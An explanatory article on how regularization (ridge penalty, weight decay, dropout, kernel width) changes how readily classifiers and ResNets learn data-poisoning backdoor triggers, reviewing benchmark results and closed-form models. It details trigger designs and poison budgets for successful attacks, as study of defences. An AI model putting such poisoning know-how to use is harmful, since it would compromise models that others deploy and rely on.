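# How regularization strength, weight decay and dropout change the learning of backdoor triggers

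## What is a backdoor, and what do its learning curves show?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model give an answer chosen by an attacker when a particular pattern appears in the input. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data (data poisoning), without modifying the model directly. Crowdsourced and web-scraped datasets make this feasible because nobody checks millions of examples by hand.

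A backdoor is a rule that a model learns from a small number of unusual examples. Regularization methods, which keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, change how readily it learns such rules.

### A white square in the corner

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker picks 500 training images that do not show airplanes, paints a 3 × 3 pixel white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The victim then trains on all 50,000 images in the usual way. The simplest way to fit the labels of the 500 altered images is to detect the square, and a flexible network will learn to do that. The finished model still recognises ordinary frogs, but it classifies a frog with the white square as an airplane.

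The white square is the *trigger*. Its *trigger strength*, written α, is the size of the change it makes to an input. Strength increases when a patch covers more pixels or when a pattern laid over the whole picture is more opaque. It can differ between training and test time, and an attacker can exploit this by using a faint trigger in training and a bold one in the attack.

The attacker controls m = 500 of the n = 50,000 examples. The number m is the *poison count*, and φ = m/n, here 1%, is the *poison fraction*. Papers write the poison fraction as ε, π, ρ or θ. In this example the attacker also changed the labels. A "clean-label" attack changes only the inputs and leaves the labels correct, which is harder to spot and usually harder to make work.

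*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of test inputs from outside the target class that get the attacker's answer when the trigger is added. In the example, that means painting the square onto the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes and measuring the share that the model classifies as "airplane". Including the real airplanes could raise the rate by up to ten percentage points, because the model can classify them correctly without a backdoor. The *poison budget* is the poison fraction or count that the attacker needs to reach a stated attack success rate. A budget is hard to interpret without that rate, because reaching 50% may take a tenth of the poison needed to reach 95%.

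### Three different plots share one name

Papers on backdoors use "learning curve" for at least three plots, and much apparent disagreement comes from reading one as if it were another.

**Loss against β.** Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, hold the set of poisoned examples fixed and vary how much those examples count. They train the model on

$$w^\star(\beta) \in \arg\min_w \; L(D_{tr}, w) + \beta\, L(P_{tr}, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

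where $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $P_{tr}$ the poisoned examples, and λΩ(w) a regularization term. At β = 0 the poison has no influence, and at β = 1 a poisoned example counts as much as a clean one. The *backdoor learning curve* plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β, so here a successful attack shows up as a curve that falls. In a toy example with a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin), they compare λ = 10 with λ = 1. Under the strong penalty the loss on triggered inputs gets low only as β reaches 1. Under the weak one it is already low at small β. The steepness of the curve at β = 0, suitably rescaled, is their measure of vulnerability, the backdoor learning slope.

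**Attack success against training time.** This plot follows a single training run epoch by epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data). The *Supplementary Material of BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tracks five attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. In all five, the loss on triggered test images drops within the first epochs and settles low, while the loss on clean test images falls more slowly and settles much higher. The paper also counts "forgetting events", in which the model gets a training image right in one epoch and wrong in the next. At poison fractions of 5% and 10%, the model often forgot poisoned images less than clean ones, but at 0.1% and 0.5% it often forgot them more. Networks therefore learn triggers quickly and stably when the data is heavily poisoned, but not always when it is lightly poisoned. A regularizer that only delays the backdoor by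 some epochs may leave the finished model just as compromised.

The **poison-fraction curve** plots attack success against the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Each point is a separate model, trained to the end on a dataset with a different amount of poison, so the curve shows how much poison an attack needs. It is related to the β curve, because if the loss is a sum over examples, giving 500 poisoned images half weight affects the model about as much as giving 250 of them full weight. But the β curve stops at the amount of poison the experimenter included, and it measures loss, which can improve a good deal before any prediction changes.

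### One measured curve

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at five poison fractions for *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings. The network reaches a clean accuracy of 93.90% without poison. Their patch attack, BadNets, uses the 3 × 3 white square described above. The last column gives their results for a "blended" trigger, a cartoon picture laid over the whole image at 20% opacity. They used no defence against either attack in these runs.

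| Poison fraction | Poison count | Clean accuracy (patch) | Attack success (patch) | Attack success (blended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% | 56.11% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% | 93.30% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% | 94.88% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% | 99.92% |

With 50 patched images the attack fails. Its success rate is 1.23%, barely more than the rate at which a clean model with 6% test error would label images "airplane" by accident, which is a little under 1%. With 250 images the attack works half the time. With the 500 of the opening example it works three times in four, and clean accuracy drops by less than one point, so an owner who checks only clean accuracy has little reason to worry. The budget for a 50% success rate is therefore about 250 images, and for 90% it is between 2,500 and 5,000.

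These figures come from single runs with a fixed random seed, though the trends held when Wu and colleagues repeated their poison-ratio experiments with five seeds. All the networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, so the table shows how a backdoor fares under ordinary training practice but not how a different setting would change the results.

### Where it starts, how steep it is, where it levels off

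A training choice can change a poison-fraction curve in three ways, and they mean very different things to an attacker.

A regularizer can move the point where the rise starts. If the curve keeps its shape and slides to the right, the attacker needs more poison to get the same result. That makes the attack harder, because poisoned examples take work to plant and a larger batch is easier to find. The enlarged *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports on a defence that isolates 500 suspicious training images by how quickly their loss falls. Against one clean-label attack, all 500 isolated images were clean at 5% poison, and all 500 were poisoned at 10%. A regularizer that pushes an attacker from 5% to 10% could therefore help a defender who also runs such a filter, but do very little for one who doesn't.

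Regularization can change the steepness of the learning curve. The patch curve rises 49 points between 50 and 250 images, but only 14 points between 500 and 2,500, though both are fivefold increases. Where the curve is steep, an attacker who poisons slightly too few images gets almost nothing, and a defender who removes a modest share of the poison can undo the attack. Where it is shallow, the attacker has partial success early but needs many more poisoned images to gain the last few points.

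Regularization can also lower the plateau, the level at which extra poison stops helping. This is the only change that the attacker cannot offset by adding more poisoned examples of the same kind. Plateaus differ between datasets. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports curves for text classifiers between 0.5% and 10% poison. On IMDB film reviews, attack success is close to 100% at 1–2% poison. On a hate-speech dataset, it climbs from 0 to only about 60% at 10% poison, with most of the gain before 5%.

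How much poisoned data an attack needs depends on the trigger as well as on the training. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) found that, with 1% of the training data poisoned, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised attack success on a ResNet from 40% to over 90%.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, separate the cost of an attack from its ceiling in a model small enough to solve exactly, a single neuron with a quadratic term. They ask how strong a trigger must be at each poison fraction to reach a chosen success rate. If the neuron's features stay frozen during training, the required strength grows as $\alpha \propto \varphi^{-1/2}$ when poison gets scarce. If the features adapt to the data, it grows only as $\alpha \propto \varphi^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poison a hundredfold then costs the attacker a trigger about 3 times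 stronger, where the frozen model demands one 10 times stronger. The ceiling is the same in both cases:

$$\text{highest attack success} = \Phi\!\left(S + \tfrac{1}{S}\right)$$

Here S is the distance of each class from the midpoint between them, in units of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since S + 1/S is at least 2, this ceiling is at least 97.7%. In this model, a change in how the network trains greatly changes the amount of poisoned data needed but leaves the plateau the same. The model has no ridge penalty or dropout, so it cannot show what those do.

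### The regularizers

**Ridge penalty.** A ridge penalty adds the squared size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The model may still use large weights, but only if they reduce the loss by more than they add to the penalty. With a single weight and squared loss, the solution is $w = \sum x_i y_i \,/\, (\sum x_i^2 + n\lambda)$, so the penalty pulls the weight towards zero, most strongly for features that are rare or faint in the data (which is why it can raise the poison budget). Modellers use the penalty because small datasets contain accidental patterns, which a model memorises through large weights. They normally try several values of λ and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. Some papers sum the loss over examples and others average it, so a λ of 1 with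 a summed loss is equivalent to a λ of 1/n with an averaged one.

**Weight decay.** Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. For plain gradient descent this is the ridge penalty in another form, because the gradient of $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ is $2\lambda w$, and the update with learning rate η becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

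With a decay setting of 0.0005 (2λ in the formula) and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.99995. Over the 391 steps of one CIFAR-10 epoch at a batch size of 128, this would shrink a weight that gets no other updates by about 2%. Weight decay is a default in most neural-network training because it takes almost no computation and usually improves accuracy on new data. It is not equivalent to ridge under optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately. Normalization layers preserve the equivalence but change the effect of both ridge and weight decay. Where such a layer cancels the overall scale of the weights before it, shrinking those weights does not change the model's output and mainly makes later training steps larger relative to the weights.

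At each training step, dropout switches off a new random selection of units (or inputs), each with probability p. The units that stay on are usually scaled up by 1/(1 − p) to compensate, and all units are on at test time. Because any unit may be missing, the network cannot rely on a single unit or one fragile combination, and has to spread the evidence across many units. The effect resembles averaging over many smaller networks that share weights. Dropout is used mainly when a network has large fully connected layers and too little training data for their size.

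**Stiffness.** A model is stiff if its output cannot change much over a short distance in input space. The usual way to make this exact is a bound K, the Lipschitz constant:

$$\lvert f(x) - f(x') \rvert \le K \,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The smaller K is, the less the model's output can change when its input changes slightly. One can keep K small by limiting how much each layer stretches its input, by penalising the gradient of the output with respect to the input, or, in kernel methods, by letting each training example influence a wider neighbourhood. This is usually done so that sensor noise or a slight shift of the camera doesn't change the answer. It matters for backdoors because a trigger is a small change to the input that has to cause a large change in the output. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports that under strong enough poisoning, the direction in which the loss curves most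 sharply lines up with the trigger.

### A smaller attack, or a larger budget?

There is evidence that some settings of these measures weaken backdoors. Cinà and colleagues found a *safe region*, a range of regularization settings where clean accuracy stays high and attack success stays low. They argue that a model has to become considerably more complex to learn the trigger, and that sufficient regularization prevents this. It is unclear whether the region would persist with more poisoned data, or whether regularization only increases the amount an attacker needs.

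A test at a single poison fraction cannot show whether a stronger penalty prevents the backdoor or only raises the amount of poison needed. Suppose the penalty shifted the whole patch curve in the table to the right by a factor of ten and changed nothing else. At 1% poison, attack success would fall from 74.73% to 1.23%, and anyone who tested only there would report that the penalty had stopped the attack. At 10% poison, attack success would still reach 74.73%.

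Testing only on the plateau can hide a regularizer's effect. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simple classifiers on two image datasets with 5% to 20% of the data poisoned, and attack success was between 96.67% and 100% in every condition. A regularizer could double or triple the amount of poison the attack needs and barely change those results. To tell whether regularization shifts the rise or lowers the plateau, an experiment has to vary regularization and the poison fraction together, from the point where the attack fails to the point where more poison stops helping. It also has to report clean accuracy throughout, because a penalty strong enough to ruin the model will also remove the backdoor.

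## How is the backdoor learning slope calculated, and what did it find?

Cinà and colleagues introduced the safe region at a workshop in 2021, extended it to neural networks in 2022, and published the full study in a journal in 2024. To compare how readily dozens of differently tuned classifiers learn the same trigger, they reduced each classifier's curve of loss against β to one number, its slope at β = 0.

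### From a curve to a single number

Cinà and colleagues use calculus to find the slope from the clean model alone. One could also measure it by training without poison, training again with β at 0.01, and seeing how far the loss on triggered inputs drops.

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for everything that training minimises: the clean loss, plus β times the poison loss, plus λ times the penalty. The loss on triggered test inputs $P_{ts}$ depends on β only through the trained weights $w^\star$, so the chain rule splits its derivative in two:

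$$\frac{dL(P_{ts}, w^\star(\beta))}{d\beta} = \nabla_w L(P_{ts}, w^\star)^\top \, \frac{dw^\star}{d\beta}$$

The first factor is the gradient of the triggered loss with respect to the weights, which any training library can compute. The second is how much the best weights, $w^\star$, change as β grows. This is harder to compute because $w^\star$ is the result of a whole training run.

The way round this is that training stops at a minimum, where the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero. If β changes a little and the weights settle at the new minimum, the gradient there is zero too. The extra pull from the poison and the shift in the weights must therefore cancel:

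$$\nabla_w L(P_{tr}, w^\star) + H\,\frac{dw^\star}{d\beta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dw^\star}{d\beta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(P_{tr}, w^\star)$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. The poison pulls on the weights, and the weights give way most where the objective is flattest. Putting the pieces together, at β = 0:

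$$\frac{dL}{d\beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0} = -\,\nabla_w L(P_{ts}, w^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_w L(P_{tr}, w^\star)$$

When $\Omega(w) = \lVert w \rVert^2$, the penalty adds 2λ to every diagonal entry of H, so a larger λ makes all the weights harder to move.

Both losses are sums over examples, so the product in this expression splits into one term for each pair of a poisoned training image and a triggered test image. Each term is an *influence function*, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang used in 2017 to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples. The derivative is the combined influence of all the poisoned training images on all the triggered test images.

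The raw derivative is negative when the attack works, and it has no lower limit. Cinà and colleagues flip its sign and squeeze it into a fixed range:

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{dL}{d\beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right) \in [-1, 1]$$

A θ near 0 means that adding a small amount of poisoned data barely changes the loss on triggered inputs. A θ near 1 means that the loss falls sharply, and a negative θ means that it rises.

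In a toy example, a weight w reads a single pixel that is 0 in every clean image and 1 in the 150 poisoned ones. The other weights stay fixed and give each poisoned image a score of −1, while the attacker wants +1. The loss is the squared error. Clean training leaves w at 0, since only the penalty acts on it. Each poisoned image's score is then off by 2 and contributes a gradient of −4, for a total of −600. The curvature in w is 2λ, so dw/dβ is 600/(2λ) = 300/λ. The average loss on triggered test images also has gradient −4, and multiplying this by dw/dβ gives a raw derivative of −1,200/λ.

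| λ | Raw derivative | Slope θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 0.56 |
| 100 | −12 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −1,200 | 0.9995 |

The arctangent separates the first three rows well, but between the last two, a hundredfold change in the derivative changes θ by only 0.05. Even after the rescaling, θ depends on the units of the loss. Summing the test loss over 500 images instead of averaging it makes the derivative 500 times larger, which gives a different θ for the same model. The formula also describes only the start of the curve, which can level off soon afterwards.

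### Easy tasks and a class-swapping attack

Most of Cinà and colleagues' experiments are two-class problems with 1,500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, MNIST (small grey handwritten digits) or Imagenette (ten classes of the much larger ImageNet photograph collection). On MNIST they picked the pairs that their models separated best, which were 7 against 1, 3 against 0 and 5 against 2. On CIFAR-10 they followed earlier work and used airplane against frog, bird against dog and airplane against truck. On Imagenette they chose pairs at random, such as tench (a fish) against truck. The MNIST choice favours the defender a little, since a classifier can be heavily regularized on an easy task without losing much clean accuracy.

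The experiments compared four classifiers. The three linear ones were a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression and a ridge classifier (least squares with a ridge penalty). The fourth was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. On MNIST, the classifiers took raw pixels as input. On the other two datasets, they took features from AlexNet, an older image network that was already trained and kept fixed, so they could learn a trigger only if it changed those features.

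The trigger on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is a random patch in the bottom-right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and 8 × 8 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette it is a faint pattern laid over the whole picture, with a cap on how much it can change any pixel. A stronger attack doubles the width of the patches, to 6 × 6 and 16 × 16, and raises the Imagenette cap from 10, at which the pattern is almost imperceptible, to 75.

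The attack aims to make the classifier label triggered airplanes as frogs and triggered frogs as airplanes. A linear model can't do this with one patch, because the patch adds the same amount to every image's score and so pushes both classes in the same direction. Each class therefore has its own patch. Attack success here is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the opposite class, so a clean model with 5% test error would have an attack success of about 5%.

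The curves against β come from training sets with 1%, 10% and 20% of the data poisoned (15, 150 and 300 images). The linear models were trained with ten different penalties, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The RBF machine was trained with every combination of ten penalties and five settings of the kernel parameter γ, 50 in total.

### What the penalty did

On the β curves, the loss on images containing the trigger falls more steeply when λ is smaller or the poison fraction is larger. Flexible classifiers learned the trigger quickly even from the smaller poison fractions, and their loss on clean images hardly changed. Heavily regularised classifiers generally learned the trigger slowly.

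The slope tracked attack success well for these models. In the workshop version, Cinà and colleagues plot attack success against slope for the RBF machine on CIFAR-10, and the points lie roughly on the diagonal, with a slope of 0.5 corresponding to about 50% attack success. Clean accuracy stayed high across the whole range of slopes, so the safe region is where the slope is low. To check the slope, they also trained an RBF machine on the poisoned data at every combination of λ and γ, and again found a region with high clean accuracy and low attack success.

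The workshop version also lists attack success for pairs of penalties, with 10% of the data poisoned. These are the results for the main task on each dataset:

| Task | Classifier | Heavy penalty | Attack success | Light penalty | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 vs 1 | Logistic | λ = 10 | 28% | λ = 0.01 | 96% |
| | Linear SVM | λ = 100 | 19% | λ = 0.1 | 96% |
| | Ridge | λ = 1,000 | 3% | λ = 1 | 100% |
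| CIFAR-10, airplane vs frog | Logistic | λ = 1,000 | 42% | λ = 0.1 | 93% |
| | Linear SVM | λ = 10,000 | 32% | λ = 0.1 | 92% |
| | Ridge | λ = 10,000 | 27% | λ = 100 | 95% |

Results for the other four class pairs look the same. Across all 18 comparisons, attack success ranges from 2% to 45% under the heavy penalty and from 85% to 100% under the light one. Cinà and colleagues report clean accuracy above 90% at every setting on both datasets, except for one RBF machine that fell to 75%. The heavy penalties therefore lowered attack success without a general loss of accuracy.

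However, the results counted as "safe" vary widely. The ridge classifier at 3% almost ignores the trigger, but the logistic classifier on CIFAR-10 still misclassifies 42% of triggered images. Ordinary errors would account for less than 10%, so the trigger flips about one image in three, which is enough for many attacks.

Values of λ are hard to compare across datasets because the penalty depends on the scale of the features. This is probably why the AlexNet features of CIFAR-10 needed values up to a hundred times larger than raw MNIST pixels did. The losses are also sums over 1,500 images, so a λ of 1,000 corresponds to about 0.67 under an averaged loss.

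### A sentence that points the wrong way

Cinà and colleagues write that the safe region for linear classifiers "equals low-regularized classifiers". Taken literally, this reverses their finding and their advice. The sentence appears in both the 2022 preprint and the journal version, where they conclude that designers should regularize as much as accuracy allows.

The table above settles which is right, provided that its λ is the strength of the penalty. Support vector machines usually use a different setting, C = 1/λ, where a small C means a heavy penalty, so the table would mean the opposite if its λ were actually C. The loss curves rule that out. For the logistic classifier on MNIST, the vertical axis runs to about 5 at λ = 10 and to about 15 at λ = 0.01. A logistic loss near 15 requires a model that is very confident in wrong predictions. That takes large weights, which a heavy penalty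 would prevent. So λ = 0.01 is the light penalty, and the backdoor succeeds under it.

Elsewhere the same authors do seem to have mixed up the two symbols:

- The workshop paper puts the best trade-off where "λ and γ are small" and, in the same sentence, calls that classifier strongly regularized. That is true of a small C and false of a small λ.
- On the poster for the same workshop, Cinà and colleagues describe the robust, low-complexity classifiers as those with small C and small γ.
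- In an experiment that looks for the training images with the most influence on one prediction, the captions assign the "high-complexity" SVM a λ of 0.01 on MNIST and the "low-complexity" one a λ of 0.001. These labels fit only if the numbers are values of C.
- The grid that the journal version gives for the linear models' λ stops at 100, yet the figures use penalties up to 100,000. Read as a grid of C, it covers λ up to 10,000, and up to 100,000 on Imagenette, which takes in all but one of the values in the linear models' figures.

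The linear models' safe region is therefore at strong regularization, as it is for the RBF machine. The paper's sentence suggesting otherwise is almost certainly a mix-up between C and λ, and quoting it would wrongly present this study as evidence that regularization helps backdoors. Other studies do find that regularization helps backdoors, but in other models and for other reasons.

### Kernel width

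The RBF machine has a second control on its flexibility. It judges how alike two images are by

$$K(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2)$$

so a small γ gives a wide kernel, in which each training image affects predictions far around it. Cinà and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on MNIST, and ranges five and fifty times lower on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

A small γ keeps the kernel similarity between a digit and its patched copy high. A 3 × 3 patch on pixels between 0 and 1 adds at most 9 to the squared distance between them, so at γ = 0.0005 their similarity is at least 99.5%. Classifying one as a 7 and the other as a 1 would require a very large change in the machine's output over a tiny difference in similarity, which the penalty discourages. At γ = 0.05 the similarity can fall to 64%, which gives the machine more room to treat patched digits as a separate group.

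In the experiments, lowering γ flattened the backdoor learning curves on all three datasets and left the loss on triggered samples higher. The best trade-off combined a small γ with a large λ. Cinà and colleagues judge that the penalty, λ, matters more than γ.

### Stronger triggers shrink the region

With the larger patches and the more visible pattern, the curves fell faster, the slopes rose, and fewer settings combined high clean accuracy with low attack success. Some tasks may have had no such setting. The vertical scale starts at about 0.5 in the plot for linear SVMs on CIFAR-10 with the 16 × 16 patch, and at about 0.6 in the plot for ridge classifiers on Imagenette with the visible pattern. Both plots include the attack success of every penalty tried, so it seems that no setting in the grid brought attack success much below half. A penalty heavier than any in the grid might have, with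 an unknown loss of clean accuracy.

The region depends on both the model and the attack, and whoever runs the classifier can't choose the attacker's patch. A penalty that looks safe against an 8 × 8 patch may not be safe against a 16 × 16 one, even with the same 150 poisoned images.

Cinà and colleagues conclude that more poison also shrinks the region. This is plausible, and the β curves do get steeper as the poison goes from 1% to 20%. But they plotted attack success for the convex models only at 10% poison, and their curves at 20% show only loss. The study therefore has no curve of attack success against poison fraction for any linear model, so it is unclear whether the heavy penalties would still prevent the backdoor at 20% or 30% poison.

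### Do the weights have to grow?

To test their idea that a model must become more complex to learn a backdoor, Cinà and colleagues followed the weights of each convex model as β went from 0 to 1, using two measures:

$$\rho = \lVert w_\beta \rVert, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{w_0^\top w_\beta}{\lVert w_0 \rVert \, \lVert w_\beta \rVert}\right)$$

The first is the length of the weight vector, which ridge regularization penalizes. The second measures how far the vector has turned away from $w_0$, the weights learned without poison. It is 0 when the direction is unchanged, 0.5 when the vectors are at a right angle and 1 when the direction is reversed.

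In the linear classifiers, ρ rose as the poisoned samples were given more weight, meaning the weight vectors grew longer. They also changed direction, with ν reaching about 0.3 for logistic regression on MNIST, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. Plots of the weights of the SVM for 7 against 1 show that the extra length came from large values in the bottom-right corner, exactly where the patch sits. That corner is almost always black in handwritten digits, so a clean classifier doesn't need weights there, and learning the backdoor means building them from zero.

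The RBF SVM learned the trigger without notable weight growth when γ was large and λ was small, because it was already flexible enough. Its weights had to grow only when γ was small, which makes it act much like a linear model. Among the digit pairs, 5 versus 2 was also an exception, because its clean classifier was already complex and the backdoor added little to that.

So the claim that a backdoor requires more complexity holds for models with little spare capacity. If a model has more capacity than its clean task needs, it can use the surplus to learn a backdoor, and a penalty that permits the surplus does little to prevent it. That is a reason to doubt that the result carries over to neural networks, which usually have a lot of spare capacity. Cinà and colleagues did not measure ρ or ν in networks, since the effect of a weight there depends on its layer.

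### The neural networks

Cinà and colleagues left open in their 2021 workshop paper whether the findings extend to deep models. In later versions, they added ResNet18 and ResNet50, standard image networks with 18 and 50 layers. They fine-tuned pre-trained copies on all ten Imagenette classes for 10 or 50 epochs, with 5% or 15% of the data poisoned. The attacker's target for each poisoned image was the class after its true class in the list, so the network has to recognise the true class before it can output the target.

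The exact formula for the slope is unstable in deep networks, where influence functions are known to be fragile. For these models, the slope was instead estimated by retraining with β = h and dividing the change in loss by h. The slopes below use the smallest and largest h tested.

| Network | Poison | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Slope (h = 0.01) | Slope (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
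| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 0.9955 | 0.9026 |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 0.9986 | 0.9281 |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 0.9965 | 0.9169 |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 0.9992 | 0.9377 |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 0.9955 | 0.9189 |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 50 | 97.2% | 88.9% | 0.9987 | 0.9384 |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 10 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 0.9966 | 0.9231 |
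| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 98.9% | 95.1% | 0.9992 | 0.9403 |

At 5% poison, stopping after 10 epochs instead of 50 lowers the attack success rate by 11 points on ResNet18 and 9 points on ResNet50. At 15% poison, it lowers the rate by less than one point on either network. But ResNet18's clean accuracy falls by about 1.5 points at both poison levels, which is large relative to its initial error rate of 2.6%. ResNet18, the smaller network, is also harder to backdoor. Its attack success rate is 30 points lower than ResNet50's at 5% poison and 10 epochs, and about 6 points lower at 15%.

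This is what we would expect if short training and small size raised the poison budget but barely changed the plateau. Two poison levels aren't enough to establish that, but these are the only runs in the study that report attack success at more than one poison fraction, and in them tripling the poison outweighs the effect of training length.

The slope does not reliably track attack success in these networks. At h = 0.01 it is above 0.99 in every row, while attack success runs from 41.6% to 95.1%. Tripling the poison rate more than doubles attack success on ResNet18 after 10 epochs, but the slope stays at 0.9955 to four decimal places. The slope also ranks some models in the wrong order. ResNet18 with 5% poison and 50 epochs has a slope of 0.9986 and an attack success of 52.6%, while ResNet50 with 15% poison and 10 epochs has a lower slope of 0.9966 but an attack success of 94.4%. These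 two models are still in the wrong order at h = 1.

Part of the trouble is the arctangent, as in the toy table. Undoing it turns 0.9955 into a raw derivative of about −141 and 0.9992 into about −796, so the scale hides a more than fivefold difference. But that difference follows the number of epochs much more closely than the success of the attack, probably because a network trained for longer is more confident about the true class, so its loss on the attacker's label starts out higher and has further to fall. The size of that fall is a poor guide to how many predictions flip. Cinà and colleagues read the uniformly high slopes as a sign that these networks are highly vulnerable, which fits the 15% rows better than the first one.

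A bigger gap between the experiment and the advice is that the network experiments varied only training length and network size, not a ridge penalty, weight decay or dropout. None of the three appears in the described training recipe (plain gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256). Training for fewer epochs does limit how far weights can move, which is why people often treat early stopping as a form of regularization. But it also limits how many times the network trains on each poisoned image, which a penalty does not.

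The network's initial weights also matter. Torchvision, the library that supplied the networks, offers ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet, and Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet. A pre-trained network can already tell a church from a parachute before fine-tuning starts, so the trigger is the only new thing it has to learn. Ten epochs are then enough for 96% clean accuracy, and stopping early seems to sacrifice little of it. A network that starts from random weights has to learn the clean task and the backdoor in the same epochs, so stopping it early might reduce clean accuracy far more.

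In the journal version, Cinà and colleagues still recommend tuning λ, the number of epochs and the number of neurons to regularize as much as accuracy permits. Their results support this for linear models and RBF machines with 10% poison and a modest trigger. For deep networks, the only support is a gain of 9 to 11 points from shorter training at 5% poison, with almost no gain at 15%.

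## Why does a ridge penalty raise the number of poisoned examples needed?

Cinà and colleagues' results for linear classifiers don't show how much more poison would have overcome a heavy penalty. A few models are simple enough to solve on paper for any penalty and any amount of poison, so we can calculate the answer for them.

Much of the theory leaves the penalty out. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, explain a backdoor's effect by the poison ratio, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. Two more recent models include the penalty strength λ, and in both a stronger penalty usually forces the attacker to use more poison. In one, the amount needed grows in proportion to λ. In the other, it levels off, and in the example worked out below it never quite triples.

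### Many copies of one poisoned example

The first model comes from *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* and uses kernel ridge regression. This method scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

The kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the coefficient $c_i$ sets the weight of training example i. Labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The method is often used as a simplified model of neural networks because an infinitely wide network trained with the squared loss behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel.

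Training minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared size of the function f. At the minimum, every training example satisfies

$$n\lambda\, c_i = y_i - f(x_i)$$

An example's coefficient is therefore its remaining error divided by nλ. When the penalty is light, an example can have a large coefficient even if its remaining error is tiny, but when the penalty is heavy, even an example that the model gets badly wrong has little effect on the predictions.

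Now suppose that the attacker plants m poisons that are almost identical, all with the label +1. Any two of them are then as similar to each other as one is to itself, and k stands for that similarity. Suppose also that the clean examples have no effect on the score near the poisons. By symmetry all m coefficients are equal, so call each of them c. The score at any poison is kmc, and the condition above becomes

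$$n\lambda\, c = 1 - kmc \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{n\lambda + km}$$

A triggered test input whose similarity to the poisons is $k_0$ gets a contribution of $k_0 c$ from each of them. The total shift in its score is

$$\Delta f = k_0\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + km}$$

When m is small, the km term in the denominator is negligible, and the shift is about $k_0 m/(n\lambda)$. Each new poisoned example then adds about the same amount, and doubling λ halves that amount, so the attacker needs twice as many examples for the same shift. When m is large, nλ is negligible and the shift approaches $k_0/k$, which does not depend on λ. The shift reaches half of this limit at m = nλ/k.

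This table gives the share of full influence, km/(nλ + km), for k = 1:

| Number of copies | nλ = 50 | nλ = 500 | nλ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 500 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

In the middle column, with 50,000 training examples and λ = 0.01, 50 poisons get 9% of their full influence. A class of 5,000 clean images would get 91% if its images were as similar to one another as the poisons are. Ridge therefore weakens a small group of poisons in the same way as the accidental patterns it is meant to suppress.

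Multiplying both the penalty λ and the number of poisoned examples by ten leaves the poison's share of its full influence unchanged. A heavier penalty therefore shifts the whole influence curve to the right on a plot with a logarithmic poison axis, without changing its shape or plateau. At any λ, reaching 90% of full influence takes nine times as many poisoned examples as reaching half.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found the same general shape in a linear regression on random data. Attack success first grows in proportion to the poison fraction, then flattens. It also rose steeply and then levelled off in their tests on MNIST digits, and on ImageNet with an 18-layer network.

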